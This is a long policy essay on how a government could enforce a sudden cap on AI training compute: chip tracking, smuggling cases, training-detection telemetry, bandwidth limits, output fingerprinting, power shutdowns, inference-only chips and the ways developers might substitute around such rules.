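New chips are easier to track than existing ones because officials can start counting them before anyone has bought them. In Koopmanschap and Barten's scheme, the authorities would follow every AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a supervised data centre, and would refuse transfers elsewhere by default. They would stop production at any factory whose output they could not track. The sender and recipient would both report serial numbers at each handover, so officials would notice within days if a chip had been sent but not received.

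The records are reliable only if companies file them honestly, and some don't, as a US investigation called Operation Gatekeeper found. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them, and the scheme received more than $50 million in transfers from China. Epoch AI's own tally includes only 1,776 chips from this case, the number believed to have reached China according to the plea deal.

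According to The Wire China, prosecutors charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, with conspiracy. Both have pleaded not guilty, and the accusations remain unproven. The complaint against Gong alleges that his associates bought chips through intermediaries who claimed to be supplying customers in the United States or in countries where exports needed no licence. It alleges that workers at American warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company, and that the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts.

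If the allegations are true, a register that tracked chips only to the first buyer would have shown nothing wrong. Keeping each chip on the seller's account until the final site confirms installation would fix this. Customs officers can also open a sample of parcels described as ordinary computer parts, especially when the sender is a new company with no obvious use for them.

Payment records offer another way to detect diversion. In a separate case, US authorities allege that ALX Solutions, a small Californian company, sent at least 20 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia that never paid it. Companies in Hong Kong and China paid instead, including one payment of $1 million, according to Strohm and Shepard in *Two Chinese nationals held in US for smuggling Nvidia AI chips*. A lawful sale may also involve a separate payer, but a bank or export officer who saw both the shipping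 and payment records would have good reason to question these payments.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a cloud computing company based in Singapore, is a much larger case, and nobody has proved that it broke the law. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) gives the official account. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Its statement of 17 November 2026 announced no charges against Megaspeed but said prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in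 six other chip-smuggling investigations.

Six days later BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, a blacklist of organisations that need a licence to receive goods under US export control. BIS will review their licence applications with a presumption of refusal. In the rule, BIS cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not say that any took place (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). Megaspeed denies breaking export rules (Constantin, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025*, 2026).

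Press investigations of Megaspeed have produced more specific evidence. According to Epoch AI, Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's inspections catalogued servers equivalent to about 86,000. The missing 50,000 could be in China, but some could be in storage or at sites Nvidia did not visit. The Shanghai data centre with the rack of 72 chips has links to Megaspeed's former chief executive, but The Business Times says it is unclear how the rack got there. Reuters has seen Megaspeed contracts for Nvidia equipment worth $13.3 billion, including some with a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. The documents do not show any of the equipment reaching China, according to Sostav's *Megaspeed, оказавшаяся в центре скандала, заключила контракты на $13,3 млрд*.

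Seventeen months passed between the visit to Megaspeed and the blacklisting, a discouraging delay for anyone planning a sudden limit. Senator Maria Cantwell accused the Commerce Department of delaying restrictions despite repeated warnings, MeriTalk reports. Nvidia acted faster, and The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) advises companies that a supplier may cut them off before any government does. But shipping records seen by Reuters show Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary importing Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026 from suppliers including a Gigabyte unit, according to The Straits Times. If the records are accurate, purchases may have continued through other companies after Nvidia's decision. To cut off a buyer, a manufacturer also has to prevent everyone who resells its chips from supplying that buyer.

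The blacklisting may also not cover chips made outside the United States. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says BIS did not apply the provision that would extend the listing to them, according to HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026). The gap is probably narrower than it sounds, because the November rule separately requires licences for advanced chips going to all three countries.

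Once officials blacklist a company, its business partners may cut ties before anyone has secured the chips. After the listing, the data-centre operator DayOne ended its relationship with Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026). A tenant that has to leave a data centre must move its servers elsewhere, so officials should count and seal the hardware before they publish a blacklist, or order the landlord to keep it in place.

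### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, or about a third of China's total compute. Its 90 percent confidence interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rented abroad. Epoch estimated the flow from both ends.

At the export end, Epoch added up the chips that indictments and news reports described as diverted or missing, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for exaggerated allegations and undetected smuggling. Its central guess, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that investigators and reporters have detected a quarter of the total. The main text gives a plausible range of 10 to 80 percent, although a footnote gives 10 to 60. This method produced a median estimate of 530,000. That is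 less than half of what dividing 282,000 by a quarter would give, because Epoch discounted the individual cases and its model allows for the possibility that no Megaspeed chips went to China.

At the Chinese end, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. It then added an allowance for buyers who imported chips without a dealer. This gave a median of 700,000 chips. Epoch ran both calculations thousands of times with randomly chosen inputs and averaged the results, giving more weight to the export-side estimate.

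The agreement between the two ends is reassuring, but both have weaknesses. Two cases, Megaspeed and the server maker Supermicro, account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in the allegations. Prosecutors have charged several Supermicro employees over $2.5 billion worth of servers. The indictment alleges that most of the servers went to China, but the only arrivals it states explicitly are $510 million worth in April and May 2025. The Megaspeed figure is the gap between imports and Nvidia's inspections, and no charges support it. An earlier estimate by the analyst Aqib Zakaria, which put the cumulative total at 452,000 H100-equivalents, seems to support Epoch's result but is not independent of it, because Zakaria started from CNAS's figure for 2024 and Epoch borrowed much of CNAS's dealer calculation.

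Even the low end of Epoch's range is more than the hidden 1 percent in the earlier example. But these chips are hidden mainly from American officials. Selling them is legal inside China, and dealers advertise them openly, so if the Chinese government imposed its own limit, it could find many of them by asking dealers who their buyers were.

### Checking where a chip is

Officials could check a chip's location by timing its replies. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its circuits, and the computer measures how long the reply takes. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A chip that replies this quickly to a computer in the Malaysian state of Johor cannot be in Hong Kong,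 which is about 2,600 kilometres away.

A cheat can make a chip appear farther away than it is by delaying its reply, but cannot make it appear nearer unless someone has copied the chip's secret key. A slow reply may only mean a poor connection, so officials should treat it as grounds for a visit. A missing reply is harder to interpret because many lawful owners keep their machines off the internet. The check gives the chip's location but doesn't identify its user.

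The US government was exploring location tracking in August 2025, according to Strohm and Shepard. If a limit were imposed tonight, location checks could cover only chips that already have suitable keys and whose owners install the software. The checks would be most useful for new chips, if sellers made regular replies to them a condition of the warranty. Nvidia already says it gives diverted products no service, support or updates, but it can refuse these only when it knows a product was diverted.

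Malaysia's planned disclosure rule would use paperwork for a similar purpose, because officials could compare a data centre's chip imports with its power use. A site that has imported 10,000 H100s should draw about 10 megawatts when they are all working. If it never draws more than 6 megawatts, officials should ask to see the other 4,000 chips. They may be in storage until a new hall is ready, and an inspector can check this in an afternoon. The rule would not catch a buyer that never sends its chips to a data centre, so customs officers would still have to watch the ports. Malaysian customs intercepted at least five illicit shipments of advanced chips in 2026, according to The New Indian Express.

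### When smuggling stops paying

Officials will never inspect every shipment, so they also need smugglers to expect a loss. Suppose a smuggler who succeeds makes a profit of *m* times the value of the shipment, and one who is caught pays a fine of four times its value. If *p* is the chance of being caught, smuggling breaks even when the expected profit equals the expected fine:

**(1 − p) × m = p × 4, so p = m ÷ (m + 4)**

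At a profit margin of 50 percent, smuggling loses money on average once the chance of being caught exceeds 11 percent. At a margin of 100 percent, the threshold is 20 percent. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which would give a margin of about 50 to 100 percent before paying for transport and middlemen. If officials also seize the goods, the smuggler loses their value too, and the threshold at a 50 percent margin falls to 9 percent.

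The fine of four times the value is an assumption, and actual penalties can be much lower. Hao Global faced a maximum fine of twice its gross gain. If a court counted only the profit as gain, a smuggler with a one in three chance of being caught would break even, regardless of the profit margin. Individuals must also weigh the risk of prison, and Hsu faced up to ten years, but the buyers and financiers may be in a country that will not extradite them.

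By this arithmetic, a fine of four times the value should already deter most smuggling, since Epoch's central guess is that a quarter of it is detected. But detection often means that a newspaper or an investigator learns about a shipment months later, when the chips and the money are gone. If only one in four detected smugglers pays the fine, the effective chance of punishment is about 6 percent, and smuggling at a 50 percent margin is still profitable.

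Governments can improve their odds of collecting a penalty by taking the money in advance. An exporter sending chips to a high-risk country could leave a deposit and get it back when an inspector, or a run of successful location checks, confirms that the chips are still at the declared site a year later. Honest exporters would lose some interest on the deposit. A shell company could no longer avoid the penalty by closing down, because the government would already have the money.

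## Checking what declared chips are used for

An owner can declare 10,000 H100s, show them all to an inspector, and still train a forbidden model on them that night. Officials can use a register to find out whom to ask about a chip, but to enforce a sudden limit they also need to know what the chip is computing. This is hard to determine because training a model and running it use much of the same arithmetic.

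Training a dense model takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, and some checks are based on signs of this extra work. Both training and inference pass the text forward through the model to get a prediction, which takes two operations per parameter for each token. Training takes four more, for a total of six, because it also works backwards from the error to find how each parameter should change.

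Reinforcement learning makes those signs fainter. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make good attempts more likely. Making the attempts is inference, and it takes a lot of chip time because generating text needs much memory but little arithmetic. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) puts the use of a chip's arithmetic units during this work at less than 10 percent. Suppose a chip runs at 5 percent of its peak arithmetic speed when generating text and 40 percent when learning from it. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter and learning from it about 6, so each token takes 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40 units of time to generate and 6 ÷ 0.4 = 15 to learn from. Inference then takes up nearly three-quarters of the training run's chip time.

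The midnight order restricts only training. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that if a dangerous model already exists, limits on training matter less and a government has to control inference too. Inspectors would then need to know which model each chip is running as well as whether it is training one.

The table lists the main checks. The times are rough estimates for a government that has prepared nothing.

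| Check | What it measures | Access it needs | How soon | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider records | Chips, hours and customers | A cloud company's billing and technical data | At once | The purpose of a job, and all privately run sites |
| Building power | Total electricity use | A meter | Days | What the electricity is for |
| Activity readings | Each chip's power, temperature and memory use | Software on every server | Weeks in a cloud, years where the owner could falsify readings | Well-disguised training |
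| Data-flow limits | Traffic between racks | The cables | Up to a year | Training that needs little traffic |
| Rerunning outputs | Whether the declared model produced them | Recorded traffic and the model | About a year | Work whose results stay inside |
| Accounting for memory and work | How much capacity the declared work uses | The servers and test runs | About a year | Anything smaller than the measurement error |
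| On-chip mechanisms | Operations performed, or a valid licence | New chips | 5 to 8 years | Physical tampering |
| Inspectors | Code, work logs and equipment | The building and its staff | Days for a visit, months for a permanent team | Whatever they do not open |
| Verified power-off | Whether the chips have electricity | Switches and meters | The same day | Hidden generators |

### Records and electricity meters

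Officials can check rented chips most quickly through the provider's records. A customer that keeps 5,000 connected chips busy day and night for two months is probably training a model, since demand for a chatbot usually falls when its users are asleep. At a privately run site, officials would have to rely on the owner's records.

An electricity meter works at either kind of site, but it gives only a rough indication of what the chips are doing. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or 150 kilowatts on average. In a data centre that draws 100 megawatts, that is 0.15 percent of the load, too little to notice on the meter. A training run on 10,000 H100s would make up a tenth of the load, but serving customers on the same chips could draw a similar amount. The paper found no published figures on how often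 other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, is mistaken for AI training on the basis of power readings.

### What a chip's own readings reveal

Nvidia's chips already report their power draw, temperature, memory use and other physical readings, which don't expose the customer's code, data or model. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether these readings are enough to recognise training. Rahman and Tajdari took nine readings a second from each chip over 1,404 runs, which used about 117 chip-hours on nine Nvidia chip models. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, including physics simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They used the readings to build a classifier, a program that separates training from everything else.

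The classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time. It caught 98.9 percent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the other work as training. When the researchers left one chip model out of the data and tested the classifier on it, accuracy on undisguised work was still above 99 percent. A regulator could therefore use the method on a new Nvidia chip without first collecting examples from it.

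*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against people trying to fool them. Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari reported five rounds of such tests. In each round they devised new ways to disguise training, then used the results to improve the classifier. To test it on unfamiliar disguises, they withheld one family of disguises at a time and measured how many of that family it recognised. It recognised 95.2 percent on average when the evader knew nothing about its inner workings, but only 43 to 87 percent when the evader had studied an earlier version. Officials using such a program should keep its details secret and update it often.

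The classifier's best result for enforcers was catching at least 99.6 percent of disguised training that used several chips at once. Large training runs need thousands of chips, and the traffic between them leaves further signs. But the experiments never used more than eight chips together, and the average run lasted under three minutes. The list of training runs also has no category for reinforcement learning, the kind of training most likely to resemble inference. The results are encouraging for ordinary training, but they don't show how well the classifier would perform on a months-long run in a large data centre.

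Even a 3 percent error rate creates work for a regulator, because applying the classifier once to each of 10,000 lawful jobs would flag about 300 of them. The regulator can adjust the classifier to raise fewer alarms, but it will then miss more training. Alternatively, the regulator can use an alarm only as a reason to ask the customer for an explanation.

The method also depends on genuine readings. A cloud company controls its own servers, so its tenants cannot easily alter what the company sees. An owner that runs its own data centre could send false readings. Rahman and Tajdari say that monitoring such an owner would require tamper-resistant readings, a signed channel to the inspector and protection for the monitoring software. The method is therefore nearly ready for rented chips but probably years away for chips run by an uncooperative owner.

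### Slowing the traffic between racks

During ordinary training, chips repeatedly exchange corrections to the model's parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, one full exchange is 200 gigabytes. Users of a finished model mostly exchange text with it, which involves far less data. At 2,000 tokens a second per chip and about four bytes per token, a rack of 72 chips produces about 0.6 megabytes of text a second.

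An enforcer could exploit this difference by replacing the fast cables between racks with slow ones. If each rack could send only 10 megabytes a second, that would be more than enough for the text, but one exchange of corrections would take more than five hours. A large training run needs thousands of exchanges, so it would take years. The limit would also slow lawful services whose models are too large for one rack.

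*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers speed limits on outside cables achievable in the near term but calls limits built into chips speculative. It found no published analysis of what speed limit would stop advanced training while still allowing other scientific computing. Researchers are learning to train with much less communication, so speed limits will become less effective over time. They are still one of the few checks that slow a forbidden run before anyone has detected it.

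### Rerunning outputs and accounting for capacity

Inspectors can rerun a sample of inference jobs to test an operator's claim that its chips only serve a declared model. They record what enters and leaves the data centre and choose a sample. They then rerun it on computers they trust, using the same model, questions and settings, and compare the answers.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device for the recording. It sits on the data centre's links to the outside world and calculates fingerprints of all the data that passes. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The inspector receives only the fingerprints and later picks some of them to check. The operator must then produce the matching data in a secure facility, where both sides can check the rerun of the computation without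 the inspector reading the data. If the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, a random sample of 3,200 has a 96 percent chance of including at least one false record.

The design does not need a chip that both sides trust, which would be hard to find between rival countries. Light in an optical cable can be split, so each side can watch what the other side's equipment sends. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months. They have not yet tested the whole system, and it works only if someone physically monitors the site to make sure no other link exists. Ordinary answers could still carry out a small amount of hidden information, because reruns do not always match exactly.

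A forbidden run whose results stay in the building would not show up in this traffic, so inspectors also need to know whether the declared work explains how busy the machines are. They can rerun sample jobs, measure the time and memory these take, and compare the total with the site's capacity. If a site has 100,000 H100s and the declared work accounts for 95 percent of its capacity, the remaining 5,000 chips, running at 40 percent of their peak speed, could still reach the midnight order's limit in 58 days. A 5 percent margin of error is therefore much too wide for this order, even though it would be acceptable for detecting a run on most of the site.

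The inspector can also account for capacity by checking memory. The inspector tells the servers to fill their spare memory with random-looking data and then asks for pieces of it at short notice. A server can answer quickly only if it has stored the data, which leaves no room for an undeclared model. The test has to be very exact, because a hundred chips with 192 gigabytes each hold 19,200 gigabytes, and a small model of one gigabyte would take up only 0.005 percent of that.

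To hold back training with today's methods, an enforcer would probably have to meet at least one of three targets: account for more than 95 percent of the computing or memory, wipe the servers' memory every few minutes, or match outputs so closely that less than 0.01 percent of outgoing data could carry anything undeclared. The researcher who set these targets knew of no demonstration that had met them, and at first doubted that anyone could do so at short notice. After more discussion, the researcher judged that output reruns and memory tests would probably work, and expected the first prototypes within months.

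### Twenty hardware mechanisms and when they could be ready

All these checks would be simpler if the chip kept a reliable count of its operations. An H100 already has counters that record operations and data traffic, but its designers meant them for finding faults, and someone who controls the machine's basic software can access them. A more secure design would put a separate processor in a tamper-resistant case with the AI chip to monitor everything the chip sends and receives.

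Another design spreads thousands of small off-switches across the chip that each stop part of it when a licence runs out. Each switch needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 switches would use about 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls this allowance tight because protecting the switches against electrical attacks would take up more space.

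The paper rates 20 mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Provider records, power meters, inspections and cutting off cloud customers are rated "currently deployable". On-chip counting of operations, hardware off-switches and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model still need research. The paper cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

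The least mature mechanisms are the ones an international treaty would need most. Rival states cannot rely on each other's companies to report honestly, so they want evidence that a chip's owner cannot forge. A government enforcing a limit at home can compel companies to open their records and can prosecute managers who lie. The immaturity of these mechanisms therefore matters much less for the midnight order than for a treaty between the United States and China. The ratings come from a review of published work, not from tests, and may change quickly as engineers build prototypes.

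Chips do not have to be tamper-proof. The paper distinguishes between companies trying to save money, well-funded private groups, and states with specialist laboratories. For companies and private groups, tampering only needs to cost more than compliance. A state could probably defeat the protection on a few chips, but defeating it on thousands would be slow, and inspectors could look for damage. For off-switches, politics may be a bigger obstacle than engineering, because countries that import chips would be giving a few exporting countries the power to disable their data centres.

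### Inspectors who stay

People can carry out some checks without new technology. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests similar full-time auditors at leading AI companies. Inspectors could ask who ordered a job, read its code and compare the answer with the company's research plans. The paper also suggests that several employees from different departments regularly sign statements that no forbidden work is under way. Such statements are inexpensive but would do little against a highly competent violator.

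AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes giving American and Chinese inspectors broad physical access to AI companies. The inspectors could read code, work logs, staff messages and chip activity but not change anything. They could start with the systems companies already use to monitor their own staff and computers. This could verify detailed rules that power readings could not, such as a ban on letting AI systems conduct AI research. It would also expose a company's secrets to a rival government, a familiar problem with arms-control inspections. Even for domestic inspections, a government would need to find enough people who can read training code and have no stake in a competitor.

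### How much privacy each check costs

Inspectors can learn nearly everything about what people are using a model for by monitoring the content of inference, but little from power and temperature readings. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* considers having software scan every user question and model answer for signs of forbidden research. Many AI companies already scan conversations for misuse, but proving to an outside inspector that they scan all of them would be much harder. The paper warns that governments could abuse such tools for surveillance or political repression.

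Fingerprinting is more private because the inspector sees only codes, but the operator has to keep the underlying traffic for as long as the rules allow a challenge. Questions that a company might otherwise have deleted within weeks could then stay in storage for years, where thieves or courts could reach them. A short challenge period would reduce this risk but give inspectors less time to investigate a late tip.

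American law may also treat the same reading differently depending on why a company collects it. Lu argues that a cloud company might count as an agent of the government if it has no reason of its own to monitor its customers' data. A company that reads power and temperature to keep its machines working has such a reason, but one that installs a training detector only because officials ordered it may not, and its customers could then challenge the monitoring as a search. Agreeing to the company's terms of service counts as consent only if the terms are clear and specific enough, so a government planning for a limit should have providers write such terms in advance.

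### Switching the chips off

An enforcer that cannot tell what a site is doing can cut its power. Officials switch off the supply, seal the switches and watch the meter. Suppose a site with 10,000 H100s falls from 10 megawatts to 0.2 megawatts, which covers its lights and security systems. Even if all the remaining power went to chips, it could run only about 200 of them, which would need four years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Inspectors would still have to look for generators and batteries, but they would not have to read any code or customer data.

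A general shutdown would affect people who have nothing to do with training. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, its users found a notice that the model was unavailable, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, but they could switch to other models. In a general shutdown they could not, and any hospital or company that relied on an AI service would have to manage without it. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) argues that governments could avoid this by stopping the development of more powerful models while leaving existing ones in use. The law could make that distinction, but on the first morning officials would have few ways to confirm that a large site was only running existing models.

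A partial shutdown would be cheaper. The government could keep the most important services running at a few large sites where it has enough inspectors, and switch off the rest. It could then switch each of those back on once the owner had accepted activity readings, slower cables and a resident inspector. Owners lose money every day their chips are off, so they would have a strong reason to install the checks quickly. Users would probably face rationing or higher prices in the meantime, and the government would have to decide whose services come first.

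### Chips that can run models but not train them

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed pausing training while keeping AI services running, perhaps for ten years. William Fithian, a statistician, and Wesley Holliday, a philosopher, both at the University of California, Berkeley, explained the plan in an interview with Nautilus. Factories would switch from making chips that can train advanced models to making inference-only chips. These would perform the operations needed to run a model efficiently but restrict others needed for training, so an enforcer would not have to work out what each new chip was doing.

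Such a chip could serve customers just as well. Yuan and Long's figures suggest that most of an ordinary AI chip's arithmetic capacity sits idle while it generates text, so a designer could trade some of that capacity for more memory. The most extreme design builds one model into the circuits, which fixes the model's parameters, so the chip cannot be used to train that model. Turing Post reports that the start-up Taalas, which raised $169 million in early 2026, is demonstrating such a chip.

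A chip built for one model loses much of its value when a better model comes out. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday accept in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that this makes model-specific chips unattractive at present, but they expect a pause on new models to make the chips a better investment.

The designers could also make a chip run only models on an approved list. This would hinder reinforcement learning, because the model making the attempts changes during training and the chip would reject the changed versions. But the chip would have to identify its model reliably, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that the closest precedent, software that blocks unauthorised copying of films and music, has a poor record.

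H100s already in data centres could still train models even after every factory had switched to inference-only designs. To replace them, engineers would have to finish the new designs, factories would have to produce millions of chips, and data centres would have to swap out their old ones. The proposal is therefore a strong control on future chips, but existing chips would still need the other checks.

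Fithian acknowledged to Nautilus that governments would need a plan for existing chips while the new ones were in production, and that the tools for checking them were still under development. He takes comfort from how large a violation would have to be to matter. He estimates that OpenAI trained its leading model, GPT-6 Astra, on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, and a violator would have to disguise at least that much activity to surpass it.

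The argument is persuasive for a pause that aims only to stop models from surpassing Astra, but weaker for a lower limit. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 10,000 H100s about a month. That is roughly a fiftieth of the chip-time in Fithian's estimate if Astra's chips were only as fast as H100s, and a smaller share if they were faster. The midnight order would therefore require much more sensitive checks than the researchers' plan, and would require them immediately.

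The plan would retire the old chips once enough inference-only chips were available. Retiring them too early would cut services to users, but waiting would mean inspectors had to watch them for longer. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an English version of the article by Eichengreen and his co-authors, also raises the possibility of internationally governed "scientific preserves" for training-capable chips. Keeping the last of these chips in a few preserves would give inspectors far fewer buildings to check, but governments would have to agree on who could use the chips and for what.

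## Substitution: other chips, other countries and less compute

A limit can fail even if inspectors find every chip and recognise every training run, because people may get the same result in a way the rule does not cover. This is usually legal, so the enforcer has nobody to prosecute and has to change the rule instead. To do that well, officials need to know how soon each substitute becomes available, what it costs the user, how an outsider would notice it and what rule would cover it.

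| Substitute | How soon | Cost to the user | How it shows | Rule that would reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips redesigned to fit under a limit | Weeks to months | Slower links or less arithmetic | Published specifications | Limits on several features at once |
| Domestic chips | Years, for large numbers | More chips for the same work | Factories and their suppliers | Controls on chipmaking equipment and memory |
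| Renting abroad | Days to weeks | Little, apart from dependence on the provider | Payments and provider records | A limit that follows the company abroad |
| Many small sites | Months | About three times as much for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP | Purchases with a common owner | Chip registers and memory limits |
| More efficient methods | Continuously | Researchers and trial runs | Strong models from small declared runs | A falling threshold, or a limit on performance |
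| More inference | At once | More compute for every answer | Heavy use by one customer | Duties on companies that run models |

Redesigned and domestic chips help a company that cannot import the best ones, but they would not help under the midnight order, which limits the training run whatever the hardware. Renting compute abroad gets round any rule that applies only within the country. Better methods and using more compute for inference weaken even a perfectly enforced cap on training compute.

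### Chips built to fit under the limit

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of AI chips that had both a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. By November the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which matched the A100's processing performance but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. The H800, a similarly modified H100, followed in 2023.

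The slower links hindered training less than the rule's drafters must have hoped. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that the run used 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of what the midnight order allows. At 40 percent of the chips' peak speed, it would take about seven weeks. DeepSeek's engineers had to write software to work around the slower links, but they could reuse it for the next model.

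BIS closed the gap in October 2023. It dropped the link-speed test, so a high TPP alone was enough to bring a chip under control. It also added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. This limit keeps designers from avoiding the controls by replacing one powerful chip with several small ones that each fall below the TPP limit.

Nvidia then produced the H20, with a TPP of 2,368, just under one of the new thresholds of 2,400. The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed, but its memory is faster. That made it poor for training but good for generating text, which depends mainly on memory speed. The US government began requiring licences for it in April 2025. The licensing policy of January 2026 caps memory speed as well as TPP, which suggests that officials had learned from the H20.

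A redesigned chip is easy to notice, because the seller has to tell customers what it can do, but officials can be slow to respond. They took about a year to respond to the A800. A rule could shorten this delay by requiring sellers to notify officials of any new chip that comes within a third of a limit, and to hold shipments until they get an answer. This would delay some harmless products.

### What Huawei can replace

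Buyers can also get around an export limit by using chips from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. According to the specifications in Rahman's paper, Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 0.6 times as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100. At the prices the paper assumes, $26,000 for the 910C and $25,000 for the H100, the same amount of 16-bit arithmetic costs about 70 percent more on Huawei's chip. The gap is wider for developers who train with 8-bit numbers, which double the H100's speed. The 910C has more memory, though, with 128 gigabytes to the H100's 80.

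The number of chips Huawei can make is probably a bigger constraint than their quality. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. If all were 910Cs, they would have about as much computing power as 120,000 H100s. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers had brought more than five times that much computing power into China by the end of 2025. Kessler's figure is well over a year old, and Huawei has had strong reasons to increase production since.

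Making chips domestically is the slowest substitute because it requires factories, lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory. Other governments can restrict the machines and the memory even if they have no influence over Huawei. Developers who switch to domestic chips also have to adapt software they wrote for Nvidia's chips.

Domestic chips mainly weaken a limit that one country imposes on another. If the Chinese government imposed its own limit on training, it could inspect Huawei's factories and ask for the company's customer list.

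### Training in somebody else's country

A company can rent chips abroad within days, and may pay no more than at home. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours at 40 percent of peak speed, which would cost $21 million at an assumed $3 an hour. Buying the 3,250 H100s needed to finish the run in 90 days would cost about $98 million at $30,000 each, excluding the building and electricity.

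The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, were training their latest language models in data centres in Southeast Asia, and that such training had increased after the United States restricted the H20 chip. The companies renting out the data centres could legally own the Nvidia chips, but the BIS rule of November 2026 now requires a licence for large arrangements of this kind.

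The rule works because the United States can threaten to cut off the data centre's future supply of American chips. A government without that power would have to regulate its own companies instead. The midnight order could forbid any company based in the country from training above 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world. Auditors could check the company's payments to foreign cloud providers, and could question the company if it had a model that its known domestic chips could not have produced.

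Such an order would not cover a foreign company founded by the same people. Only the host country's government could stop that company, and it would lose the rental income by doing so. As more countries adopt a limit, more business goes to those that don't, as happened in Kazakhstan when China closed its bitcoin mines. But large AI data centres are harder to move than mining machines, so an agreement among the few countries with most of the capacity would leave a developer with few places to go.

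### Many small sites in place of one large one

A developer might divide a training run among many sites, each small enough to escape registration. The run would still break the midnight order, but nobody would be supervising the chips. Rahman finds in a simulation that developers could exceed existing and proposed compute thresholds this way. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the run would cost about three times as much as a centralised one, but the results are very uncertain at larger scales. The simulation extends results from much smaller experiments.

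The best countermeasure to dividing work among several sites is a chip register. Dividing the work is inefficient, so the developer needs more chips in total than it would at one site, and a register that covers most of a country's chips makes them hard to collect. The register should record ultimate owners, since each site will look ordinary on its own.

Limits on unregistered hardware should also cover memory. A site's memory restricts how large a model it can work on, and some older chips have a lot of memory relative to their arithmetic speed, so a limit on speed alone could leave a site with enough unregistered chips to work on large models. But a memory limit would also affect lawful owners of inference chips, which need plenty of memory, so the rule would have to let those owners register cheaply.

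Informants and inspections are useful against a run spread over many sites because it involves more leases, deliveries and staff, and may last longer. Anyone involved can report it. Rahman is much less hopeful about slowing internet connections or watching traffic, so the limits on cables inside a data centre have no good equivalent outside it. A government could also lower the size at which sites must register, but Barnett warns that this would make tracking harder and more intrusive.

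### How a fixed threshold erodes

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less compute. If efficiency improves *g*-fold each year, a limit of *L* permits after *t* years what once took:

**L × gᵗ**

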